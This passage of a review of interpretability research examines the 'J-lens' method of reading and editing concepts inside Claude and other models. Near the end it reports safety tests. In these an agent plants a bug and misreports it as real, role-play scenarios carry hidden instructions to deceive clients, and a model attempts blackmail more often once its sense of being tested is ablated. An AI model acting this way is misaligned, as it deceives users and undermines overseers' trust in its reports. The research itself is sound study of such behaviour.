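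Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the 48 failures with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in a part of the activation that the J-lens doesn't describe. Or the part that the J-lens does describe may contain the numbers, but in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for words such as "three".

Nanda gives a reason to think that J-lens vectors may not match the directions a model uses. Many models split numbers into separate digits, so "22" has no token of its own, yet a model that computes 22 as an intermediate result probably has a direction for it. The lack of a token can't fully explain a mismatch for small numbers, which have their own tokens. But the model might use a single direction for "three", "3" and "third" that none of the corresponding J-lens vectors matches closely.

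An arithmetic example from the same paper complicates both explanations, because there the swap does work on numbers. Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "(4+17)*2+7=", which equals 49. The J-lens showed the intermediate results, 21 from the first addition and 42 from the multiplication. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer, which matches 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer, which matches 63 × 2 + 7. The number 63 led to different answers depending on which step it entered, which would be hard to explain if its vector simply contained an answer.

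Swapping the numbers written in the question worked less well. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had practically no effect, and swapping the 7 made the implied answer much more likely, but 49 remained the most likely answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. However, the edits covered only the upper half of the model's layers, so the model may instead have finished that addition before the edited layers. In either case, numbers that the model had computed were easier to replace than numbers it had read. This may also explain why the number words in the 192-swap test did so badly, since they were part of the prompt.

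### The three lenses as editing tools

Gurnee and colleagues also ran the ordinary-strength swap with vectors from the logit lens and the tuned lens. In all three Claude models, J-lens vectors changed the answer to the predicted one substantially more often than vectors from either of the other lenses. This agrees with the earlier ablation result.

The independent test on Gemma measured the difference between the J-lens and the logit lens. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model five solved examples followed by a new item, such as "France", which it completed with "Paris". They then edited the activation only at the word "France" and in a single layer, removing the "France" component and adding twice as much of "Japan". The edit counted as a success if the model then answered "Tokyo". For comparison, they also copied in the entire activation from a prompt that said "Japan", which should be close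 to the best that any edit at a single position can do.

| Task | J-lens swap | Logit-lens swap at the same layer | Random edit | Entire activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 73% | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Company behind a product | 45% | 16% | 1% | 95% |

The J-lens swap came fairly close to the copy's success rate with a far smaller edit, changing the activation by only 1 to 5 percent of its length. When the swap failed, the model kept its original answer, as Claude usually did. If the swap worked by damaging the model, the failures should have included all kinds of wrong answers.

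Zahedi and colleagues also tried a more direct edit, pushing the activation at the last position before the answer toward "Tokyo". The logit lens worked far better for this edit. Pushing along its vectors succeeded for at least 90 percent of items from about layer 7 of 34 onward, while pushing along J-lens vectors reached that rate only at layers 22 to 30, depending on the task.

In Gemma's lower and middle layers, J-lens vectors were bad at making the model say a word immediately but good at changing the country whose capital it looked up. An instruction to say a word would have produced the opposite pattern. This result helps in interpreting the spider experiment, where a skeptic could suspect that a J-lens vector is just such an instruction, since the lens finds it by measuring effects on what the model says.

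In the same experiment, hardly any J-lens swaps worked when the task was to give a word's opposite or translate it into French, although copying the entire activation succeeded 80 percent of the time for opposites and 88 percent for translations. The activation clearly contained the word and the model used it, but the J-lens vector did not capture it. There were signs of this problem in the J-lens readouts. At a country's own position, the J-lens ranked that country first or second among all words from layer 1 onward, but at layer 4 in the opposite and translation tasks, it ranked the word only about 200th at the word's own position.

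Zahedi and colleagues trace this to words with several meanings. Words with more senses in the dictionary database WordNet tended to rank lower; "flat" has 24 and "decorative" has one. Averaging over many texts preserves the effects a word has consistently. "France" has much the same effect everywhere, but the effect of "flat" depends on whether the text is about tires, music or apartments. This account could also explain why countries did so well in Claude, although nobody has tested it there. It suggests checking that the lens shows a concept before trying to swap it.

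### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has no vector for many concepts. "Tchaikovsky", for example, is not a single token, so a model writes it in pieces, starting with "tch". The vector for "tch" represents a tendency to produce those letters, which carry almost no information about the composer. The J-lens procedure can't measure the whole name either, because the probability of the second piece depends on the model having already written the first. No single position has a score for "Tchaikovsky" whose slope the procedure could compute.

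Combining the pieces doesn't solve the problem. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that "black hole" and "black coffee" share the piece "black", and that averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" gives the same result for "black hole" as for the meaningless "hole black". They also split 500 single-token words into two pieces each, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The average of the pieces was closest to the correct whole-word vector for only 23 to 67 percent of the words, depending on the model. "Air" is at least related to the meaning of "airport", whereas a piece like "tch" has no useful meaning of its own.

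Gurnee and colleagues propose a different way of making vectors, the template lens. They started from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages on varied topics that led up to the word and stopped just before it, without ever using it. The researchers ran the model on these passages, recorded the activation at the last position of each, and averaged the results. Passages of any kind have a lot in common, so they subtracted the overall average and then corrected for how much the activations vary:

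t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

Here μ_w is the average activation for word w, μ is the average over all words, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in an activation varies and how the numbers vary together. The term λI is a small stabilizing constant. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 1, and ignore λ. If the average for "Tchaikovsky" is 2 above the overall average in both numbers, the template is (2/4, 2/1) = (0.5, 2). The first number gets less weight because it often differs from its average by that much.

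Nothing in this formula is a slope, but a mathematical result called Stein's lemma connects it to the J-lens. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of activations x and a smooth function g,

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)].

If g is the probability that the next word is w, the left side is an average slope, much like the one the J-lens estimates. The right side is roughly the template, because weighting activations by g gives more weight to those where w is likely to come next. Real activations don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the lemma makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that the two vectors agree.

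The researchers tried the templates on a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap on a question about Beethoven changed "German" to "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors of the fragments "tch" and "beeth" produced neither change.

A later test used 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them with concepts longer than one token. The success rate fell sharply for these longer concepts with J-lens vectors but not with templates. For single-token concepts, the two methods worked about equally well, with templates slightly better on this set and slightly worse on the original 50 questions. These results suggest that some of the J-lens's failures come from its restricted vocabulary rather than from a lack of intermediate concepts in the model.

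The Russian-to-German result deserves more suspicion than the spider edit because of how the templates are made. Passages that lead to "Tchaikovsky" are likely to be about Russian music, so their average activation may well contain "Russian". Subtracting the average over all words wouldn't remove it, since most words have nothing to do with Russia. The swap could then insert "German" along with "Beethoven". Gurnee and colleagues report a related problem, that template readouts sometimes jump to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

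Templates also take a lot of compute, a few hundred runs of the model per word, and someone has to choose the words in advance. Gong and colleagues avoid the fixed list with a method called Concept Lens. It takes a fragment from the J-lens, such as "black", and lets the model complete it in several ways. To get a vector for a candidate such as "black hole", the researchers ask the model to remember the concept, follow the request with the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and record the activations during that sentence.

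Across 2,400 multi-step questions and five open models, Concept Lens placed the correct intermediate concept among its top ten readings 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for the template lens. Swapping the new vectors moved the models' answers toward those that fit the replacement concepts. The neutral sentence keeps Russian music out of the surrounding text, but the vector may still encode "Russian", because asking a model to remember Tchaikovsky could also make it represent his nationality.

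## Control experiments on what carries the effect

Two objections apply to every swap described so far. The first is that the result is circular. The J-lens finds directions by their average effect on a model's output, so it's hardly surprising that changing those directions changes the output. The second is that the swap may insert the answer directly. The J-lens vector for "spider" may contain a small component of "8", and the vector for "ant" a small component of "6". The swap would then exchange the numbers themselves, and the animal would play no part.

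Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They ran one experiment on when different swaps take effect, and another on which part of a concept's representation produces the effect.

### How much the definition guarantees

The circularity objection is strongest when the concept and the answer are the same word. If adding the J-lens vector for "rugby" makes a model say "rugby", we learn only that the vector's average effect holds in this case too. In the spider question, the vector's definition guarantees at most that adding "ant" makes "ant" more likely. It doesn't imply anything about "6" unless the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6". For two-hop questions, circularity mostly reduces to the smuggled-answer objection.

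Some circularity remains, because the J-lens gives more weight to directions that have large effects in general. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives which directions survive the lens's averaging. It breaks the effect of a small change into patterns that grow or shrink as they pass through the layers. A pattern's weight in the lens includes the factor e^(Tχ), where T is the number of layers it passes through and χ is its growth rate per layer. Over 40 layers, a pattern with a growth rate of 0.05 gets a factor of e², or about 7.4, while one that stays the same size gets a factor of 1. The lens also gives more weight to patterns whose effects persist across token positions and are similar in different texts. The weighting isn't necessarily strong, especially near the output.

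Gurnee and colleagues measured something similar in Claude. In the middle layers, the part of the next layer that works on each position separately amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random vectors of the same length. It barely amplified the directions that individual neurons write to. They interpret this as a sign that many parts of the model read J-lens directions. The theory suggests that some of the difference arises simply because the lens selects directions that later layers amplify. Both explanations may be true, but the amplification gives an edit along a J-lens vector an advantage over an equally large edit in another direction.

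The lens's definition still doesn't guarantee an effect in any particular case. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted the lens to Huginn, a small model that runs the same four layers repeatedly. Editing content that Huginn had computed itself redirected its output 98 percent of the time, but when they injected a concept from outside, Huginn failed to name it in all 97 attempts.

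### Which swap takes effect first

To test whether the concept swap was also inserting the answer directly, Gurnee and colleagues compared two swaps at different depths in the model. One exchanged the intermediate concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", and the other exchanged the answers, "8" and "6".

If the animal swap works only because the vector for "ant" contains a little "6", it is a weak version of the number swap and shouldn't work in layers where the full-strength version fails. It should therefore start to work at the same depth as the number swap, or later. If the model instead looks up a fact about the animal, the animal swap should start to work in earlier layers than the number swap, before the lookup happens.

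In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, or about four of the 25 sampled layers. This comparison covers only the questions on which the swap succeeded. The researchers conclude that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

The comparison also tests the alternative from the previous section, in which a model adds "something French" to "a capital". If so, "France" and "Paris" would share the French part, and swapping either one should work about equally well. Nanda notes in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that swapping the intermediate was significantly more effective in Claude's middle layers. He thinks this also rules out the simpler possibility that the two vectors point in similar directions.

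The timing result is good evidence against a smuggled answer, but one gap in the inference is that a swap can only exchange amounts that are already there. Imagine an early layer where the activation contains 2 units of "spider", 0.5 of "ant", and no "8" or "6", because the model hasn't computed either number yet. Swapping the animals adds 1.5 units of "ant". If each unit of "ant" contains 0.2 units of "6", this also adds 0.3 units of "6". Swapping the numbers does nothing, because both amounts are zero. In this example, the animal swap smuggles in the answer at a layer where the number swap has no effect yet, which is the pattern that was supposed to rule out smuggling.

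Adding a fixed amount of "6" at each depth would be a fairer comparison. I still doubt that this gap explains most of the successes, because such a small amount of "6" would have to persist through many layers and then outweigh the "8" that the model later computes.

The answer swap could also miss an early representation of the answer, because it uses the J-lens vector and an early layer might represent the answer in a different direction. The vector for the intermediate could partly contain that direction. In the Gemma experiment described in the previous section, pushing toward "Tokyo" worked from much earlier layers with logit-lens vectors than with J-lens vectors. Although this was a push at one position in a much smaller model than Claude, rather than a swap, it shows that the depth at which an answer edit starts to work can depend heavily on the vector. This is a particular concern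 for questions with numerical answers, because the J-lens did worst on number words.

The France-to-China test helps here, because it counts against a hidden trace of "Beijing" in any direction.

### A timing test without the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the order of the steps in "(4+17)*2+7=" without using J-lens vectors. To replace 21, the result of the first addition, they averaged the model's activations over many prompts where this result was 21, and over many where it was some other number. They added the difference between the two averages to the activation at a single layer, and repeated this for each layer. They did the same for 42, the result of the multiplication, and for 49, the final answer.

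| Number replaced | Where the edit changed the answer (layers numbered 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| 21 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | Only in the last few layers |

This is the order in which the calculation needs the numbers, and the depths match those at which the J-lens showed them.

Replacing the first result, 21, had no effect in the last layers, where editing the answer itself worked. If the vector for 21 had contained the final answer, it should have kept pushing toward that answer in those layers. Nanda writes in the review that getting the same result with a different method rules out a fair number of ways it could be spurious. I agree, although this is one arithmetic problem, and the model may handle facts about countries or animals differently.

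### Splitting a concept into two parts

For a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for intermediate concepts without the J-lens. For "China", they collected prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations on these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They call the result a probe, although it is a difference between averages rather than a trained classifier.

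Varying the questions makes a smuggled answer less likely. If one prompt in five asks for the capital, an activation pattern for "Beijing" that appears only in that prompt enters the average at a fifth of its strength. (A pattern that appears whenever the model processes anything about China would remain.)

The researchers then split each probe into a J-space part, made up of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, which here means its squared length. The J-space part is therefore small, but longer than the percentage suggests. If a probe has length 10, a part with 10 percent of the variance has length √10, or about 3.2, and the remainder has length √90, or about 9.5.

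They tested each part on 90 two-hop prompts and measured top-1 success.

| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The two concepts' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space parts of the probes | 61% |
| The remainders | 28% |
| The remainders, with the J-space part clamped | 6% |

The J-space parts worked as well as the original J-lens vectors, while the remainders, which held most of the variance, worked less than half as often. To answer these questions, the model apparently relies mainly on a smaller part of what distinguishes its activations for "China" from those for other concepts.

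This only partly answers the circularity objection. The researchers built the probe without the J-lens, but they split it using J-lens vectors, which favor directions with large effects on later layers, so we should expect the J-space part to have some advantage. But swapping "China" for "France" produced the answer that fits France, not the word "France", and the definition of the vectors doesn't predict that kind of effect. A useful further test would split the probe by how strongly later layers amplify each direction, without using words. If the strongly amplified part did as well as the J-space part, the connection with words would matter less than the amplification.

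### What clamping adds

The remainders still changed the answer in 28 percent of cases. They may affect the answer without going through the J-space, or later layers may use them to reconstruct the concept and write it into the J-space, which then affects the answer.

Clamping helps distinguish these possibilities. The researchers first ran the unedited model and recorded the strengths of the J-lens vectors for the original concept. They then swapped the remainder while holding those strengths at their recorded values, so any remaining successes had to come through another route. The success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent, or from about 25 prompts to 5. The 95 percent ranges are roughly 20 to 38 percent and 2 to 12 percent, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

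Gurnee and colleagues conclude that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space. This reading is natural but uncertain, because clamping both blocks a route and keeps the old concept in place at full strength.

Suppose the J-space part adds 3 points to the score of the answer that fits its country, and the remainder adds 1 point. Swapping the remainder from China to France while clamping the J-space part at China gives France's answer 1 point and China's answer 3, so the model still gives China's answer. The remainder affects the scores in this example, but top-1 success misses the effect because the top answer stays the same. The 6 percent figure therefore shows that the remainder rarely outweighs an intact J-space part, but the remainder could still affect the scores by a route of its own. Measuring how far the scores move under the clamp would show whether it does. The clamped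 activation also combines two countries in a way that ordinary text might never produce.

A more basic problem is that the clamp may hold back part of the answer as well as the concept. It fixes all the words in the J-space part of the probe, plus the concept's name if that isn't already among them. A list of 25 words for China could easily include "Beijing", in which case it would be no surprise that the answers to questions about capitals stayed the same. Swapping the J-space parts has a similar weakness, since it might bring in "Paris" along with "France", but the ordinary swap did equally well using only the vectors for the two concepts.

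One way to reduce this problem is to exclude the words for the final answer when selecting which parts of the representation to edit. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a test that did this on models that process both images and text. Given a picture of a national flag and a question about the country's capital, the model had to get from the country to its capital and then to a fact about that capital.

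Across 40 questions, editing the parts related to the country could still redirect the final answer, and editing those related to the capital as well gave more control. For comparison, replacing the model's entire internal state produced the target answer every time. The edit no longer includes the answer's own vector, but the vectors for other words can still carry traces of the answer.

### Naming a sport

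The soccer-to-rugby edit comes from a larger experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, a country or an animal, and then name it. They swapped its choice for a random item from the same category, excluding items already among the model's ten most likely outputs.

They then repeated the experiment with concept vectors built from requests to talk about each concept. As in the two-hop test, they split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder, this time using 16 J-lens vectors. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They scaled all the edits to the same size.

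| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space parts of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |
| Remainders, with the J-space clamped | 0% |

Reaching the top five is a looser standard than top-1 success, because "rugby" could rank fifth while "soccer" still ranked first. The 59 percent here therefore isn't comparable with the 61 percent in the two-hop test. The remainder succeeded only 5 percent of the time under the looser standard, but 28 percent under the stricter one in the two-hop test. The remainder may matter more for working out an answer than for naming a concept, although the two experiments built their vectors differently.

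Scaling the edits to the same size also makes the gap between 59 and 5 percent harder to interpret. The J-space part, with 6.5 percent of the variance, has about a quarter of the original vector's length, while the remainder has about 97 percent. The scaling makes the J-space part almost four times as large relative to the remainder as it was in that vector. Later layers also amplify J-lens directions more strongly. The experiment shows that an edit of a given size is much more effective in the J-space, but not how much each part contributes when the model picks a sport without editing.

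The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens strengths at every layer. In the last few layers, the J-lens vector for "rugby" is nearly the same as the row of the unembedding that gives "rugby" its score, so holding its strength fixed there nearly fixes the score itself. The remainder therefore had little chance of making the model say "rugby" by any route. The circularity objection is strongest here, and it applies to the two-hop clamp only if the words held fixed include the answer.

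The remainder may also have effects that the model doesn't report. In a forum comment, Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, describes splitting concept vectors in the same way in Llama-70B, an open model from Meta. When he inserted the part outside the J-space, the model denied that anything had been injected, but he found that this part still had causal effects. A forum comment is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because a model can do more with a concept than name it.

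### Nanda's assessment

Nanda finds the edits to intermediate concepts very persuasive. In the review, he accepts the timing comparison as an answer to the main alternative he could think of, the "something French" account. He is convinced that the model stores intermediate results in a form that researchers can edit, but not of every detail in the paper's explanation of how this works. He bases his judgment on the timing comparison, the arithmetic and the individual examples, and doesn't discuss the component split or the clamping.

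His own experiments give reason for caution. With two colleagues, he repeated the two-hop test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect in the predicted direction, which at first looked like a partial replication. But swapping the answer worked better throughout, as we would expect if the intermediate swap were only a weaker way of inserting the answer.

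Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Qwen could only answer fairly simple ones, including pairs such as France and Paris, which may be related by simple addition. The explanation he rejects for Claude may therefore be correct for Qwen on these questions. A stronger model may handle harder questions differently, so researchers can't assume that the timing result from Claude holds for another model, or even for an easier set of questions, without running the answer swap again.

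## Which answers depend on the edited concept and which do not

Most of the experiments described so far test whether changing a concept is enough to change an answer (sufficiency). A separate question is whether the model needs the concept to reach its usual answer (necessity). Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm is enough to set it off, but a real fire sets it off without anyone pressing the button.

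Suppose "spider" adds 4 points to the score of "8", and a direct association between web-spinning and eight legs adds another 3. Swapping "spider" for "ant" moves the 4 points from "8" to "6", so the model answers "6", which now has 4 points to 3 for "8". If we instead remove "spider" without replacing it, "8" keeps its 3 points and "6" has none, so the answer is still "8". The swap changes the answer even though the model could have answered correctly without the concept.

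Ablation is the usual test of whether an answer depends on a concept, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model can do without the concept, because the ablation may have left some of it behind. Nanda describes this problem in his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, where he reports work with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B. On puns and other ambiguous sentences, the J-lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean". Steering the model away from these phrases made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, but ablating them had little effect. Strong steering can make up for what an ablation leaves behind, as doubling the strength of a swap can. Nanda also doesn't rule out that the steering simply damaged the model. An ablation can also have little effect because other parts of the model take over when a concept is missing.

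### A Spanish passage that the model can call French

Whether a model needs a concept also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and checking whether the passage switches languages partway through. For each task, they swapped the concept of the passage's language for that of another language at the tokens of the question. These are the results for one Spanish passage, with "Spanish" and "French" swapped.

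| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (It contains a French sentence.) | Yes | Yes |

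Across the eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, while answers to the other two were largely unaffected. The J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four kinds of task. A concept can therefore be readable with the lens but have little or no effect on the answer.

The probing studies in the first section found that models contain information they don't use. The new result goes further by showing that the same vector, on the same passage, controls one answer and not another. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the readout couldn't tell which kind of task the model was doing or whether "Spanish" affected the answer.

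The two negative results are less certain than the positive ones. The researchers edited "Spanish" only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still continue the text by drawing on the Spanish words in the passage. The experiment shows that the continuation did not depend on "Spanish" at the question tokens, but it may have depended on "Spanish" at the passage tokens.

In the language-switch task, the problem is instead that the passage contains both of the languages being swapped. If the model represents "mostly Spanish, some French", the swap turns this into "mostly French, some Spanish", and "Yes" is still correct. Removing one of the languages would have been a better test. The sample also has only eight answers, so even if the swap had changed none of them, it might still change up to about a third in a larger sample.

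### Counting characters without a number

The second test used text broken into lines of similar length. To continue such a text, a model has to track roughly how long the current line is. Dehaene and colleagues note that earlier work found language models keep a character count to do this. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether this count is in the J-space.

Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages and three tasks: continue the text, say how long the lines are, or give the first letter of that number. At every position, they swapped each number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties inside the model. In one passage, the model's stated length changed from 46 to 65, and the first letter changed from F (for "forty-six") to S, but the model still broke the line at the same point. The eleven passages together showed the same pattern.

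An exact swap would have turned 46 into 66, not 65. The model may not have a single exact count, since in a similar task the J-lens showed several neighboring numbers at once. The first-letter question is the more convincing of the two because the model never outputs a number. It has to spell the count and pick out the first letter, and the researchers edited the vectors for numerals, which contain neither an F nor an S.

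When the model was continuing the passage, the J-lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared at 20 positions when the question was about the length, and at more than 20 when it was about the first letter. The model apparently makes the count available in words only when the task requires reporting it or calculating with it.

The missing numbers also limit what we can conclude from the unaffected line break. "Spanish" was present during the continuation task, but here both the old and the new number were practically absent, so there was almost nothing to swap. The result shows that the count that governs line breaks isn't in the J-lens vectors for numbers, but not that the model would ignore such a number if it were present. To find out, the researchers could add "66" instead of swapping it in, and see whether the lines change length.

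In another experiment, they did find information that was missing from the J-lens. They built probes for four properties, such as verb tense and programming language, and removed the J-space part of each one. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, although "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. Asking the model to *imagine* that a text had one of the four properties typically raised the word for that property in the J-lens ranking but barely changed the probe's reading. These results show that a J-lens readout can miss a property that the activations plainly contain, but this is evidence from decoding, so it doesn't establish that the model uses what the probes found.

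### Avoiding a word takes more than saying it

A third experiment removed concepts instead of swapping them. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Then they ablated "France" in either the early middle layers (38 to 54) or the late ones (75 to 92).

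Late ablation made the model less likely to say "France" in answer to either question, as we would expect because the vector in those layers is close to an instruction to say the word. Early ablation hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model say "France" about five times as often when the task was to avoid it. The model seems to use the early representation to avoid saying the word.

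The researchers used only the 63 sentences on which the model did well at both tasks, so almost any disturbance could have worsened its performance. To check for this, they made an equally large edit with a different concept from the same category. That edit raised the failure rate slightly, but much less than removing the implied concept did.

Asking whether the model needs "France" to answer is too broad, because in these layers the model could say "France" without the concept but needed the concept to avoid saying it.

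### Removing ten concepts at every position

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position. They tested light, medium and heavy ablations, which differed in the range of layers covered. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens in an ordinary run, because removing them might have stopped the model from saying an answer it had worked out.

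Removing a vector d of length 1 from an activation h means subtracting its projection:

h′ = h − (h · d)d.

Suppose we remove "ant", d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), from the activation in the second section, h = (2.3, 0.4, 5). Multiplying and adding gives h · d = 1.7, so we subtract 1.7d = (1.02, 1.36, 0) and get (1.28, −0.96, 5). "Ant" now scores zero, but the score of "spider", whose vector is (1, 0, 0), has also fallen, from 2.3 to 1.28, because the two vectors overlap. Removing ten vectors from a real activation probably weakens many more than ten concepts.

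The unedited model correctly answered nearly all of the 50 two-hop questions used for the swaps, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. This is strong evidence that the model needs something in the J-space to answer such questions. It doesn't show that the model needs the intermediate concept in particular, because the ablation may also remove the topic of the question or the kind of answer it calls for.

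In ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less. Where it did change them, the predictions often no longer reflected something the model had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The continuations were still fluent but more generic.

The researchers also ran 14 tasks, comparing the results with those of the unedited Sonnet 4.5 and of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

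| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at heavy strength | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Performance well below unedited Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia, two-hop questions, translation, writing sonnets |
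| Depends on how the model answers | Math word problems, which held up much better with written-out steps than with direct answers |

Anthropic's summary for general readers describes Claude as having "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates what the ablated model could still do. It did worse than a smaller model at translating and summarizing, which people often ask chatbots to do.

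Written-out arithmetic is easier to explain. A model that has to solve (4+17)*2+7 in one go must hold 21 and then 42 internally. If it can write "4 + 17 = 21" first, it can read the 21 from the text and do one operation at a time. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the result this way, which is plausible. But their method also favors the written-out version, because the ablation leaves the model's most likely next tokens alone. Those tokens include "21" when the model is about to write it, but not when the model answers directly. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had protected the same numbers in both versions.

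The table also suggests a simpler division than easy versus hard thinking. The tasks that the model could still do well after the ablation only required it to choose an option, apply a label or find words already on the page, while all those where its performance fell sharply required it to produce something that wasn't there. J-lens vectors represent words that a model may say later as well as next, and the ablation protects only the next one, so it could remove words that the model was preparing to use later. Small errors can also accumulate over a long answer. These problems can't explain everything, because written-out arithmetic also requires a long answer and the model still did fairly well on it. But they make it hard to conclude from the 14 tasks alone that the J-space is mainly for reasoning.

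The main control for these ablations removed random directions in the medium range of layers. Such a control is weak unless it is scaled up, because removing a random direction typically changes the activation very little. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions hold about 0.2 percent of an activation's squared length on average. Removing them tests whether deleting any ten directions is harmful, but not whether a random change as large as the one made by the concept ablations would be.

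*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) used a similar method on Google's Gemma 3 27B to study binding, the ability to keep track of which thing has which role. Removing ten J-lens vectors at the token for an entity produced a "binding deficit" of 0.284, which exceeded both the 0.05 minimum set in advance for causal involvement and the deficits from random directions. Almost all of the deficit, 0.275, was specific to binding. The result held for three versions of the lens. This makes it less likely that the damage in Claude was peculiar to one model, although the Gemma experiment tested a different ability.

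### From facts to conduct

The same kind of test can show whether a model's behavior depends on particular concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with a training method in which the model practices talking about its principles but not the behavior they call for.

They let Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks, interrupted it at a random point in each, and asked something like "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To create example answers for training, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied them to the task. They then trained it to write these reflections without seeing the principles. In the later tests, nobody asked the model to reflect.

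The first test used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one in the code. Haiku had to continue as this agent and write a progress report. Another model graded each report from 0, for explicitly admitting the bug was planted, to 1, for presenting it as real. In the second test, Haiku played a professional in 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to justify a larger fee. Here 0 meant refusing and telling the user about the instruction, and 1 meant carrying it out.

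After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent in the J-lens, even before the model started to answer. The researchers ablated the vectors for the words of this kind that had gained the most prominence, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Test | Model | Score without ablation | Score with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
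| Planted bug | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instruction | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the ablation undid most of the improvement, shrinking the difference between the original and the trained model from 0.18 to 0.03. On the second test, the difference shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the improvement apparently doesn't depend on these 63 vectors. The trained model's score did get worse, rising from 0.05 to 0.23, but the original model's score also got worse by 0.10, so more than half of that rise may have nothing to do with the training.

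The unchanged 0.25 in the first row suggests that the ablation doesn't make models dishonest in general. This is only weak evidence, because the original model had less of these concepts to remove. A stronger control would ablate concepts unrelated to ethics that had become equally prominent during training.

Another problem is that the graders scored text the model had written. Nanda considers ablations less reliable when researchers judge them by such text, because the edit may only stop the model from using certain words, and because what the model has already written affects what it does next. He makes this point about another experiment in the paper, in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive. Ablating words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced the share of runs in which the model remarked that the situation was a test from 71 to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13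 out of 180.

Nanda still thinks that the ablation did more than suppress words, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the ablated model's rate of 7 percent, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. The reflection experiment has no comparable check. Removing "honestly" and "truth" could make a confession harder to write, even if the model was just as inclined to confess.

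Nanda likes the training method but doesn't consider its success much evidence for the paper's main claims, since other theories of how language models work could also have led to the method. The ablation is more specific evidence than the training alone, but only the first test supports the idea that these concepts account for most of the effect.

### Flexible and automatic processing

Gurnee and colleagues explain the pattern across these experiments by distinguishing flexible from automatic processing. They propose that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt requires, and that a well-practiced computation can run without it.

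This fits the line-length test very well, because language models get constant practice at breaking lines but hardly any at giving the first letter of a line's length, spelled out as a word. It also fits the experiment with "France", since avoiding an obvious word takes more control than saying it.

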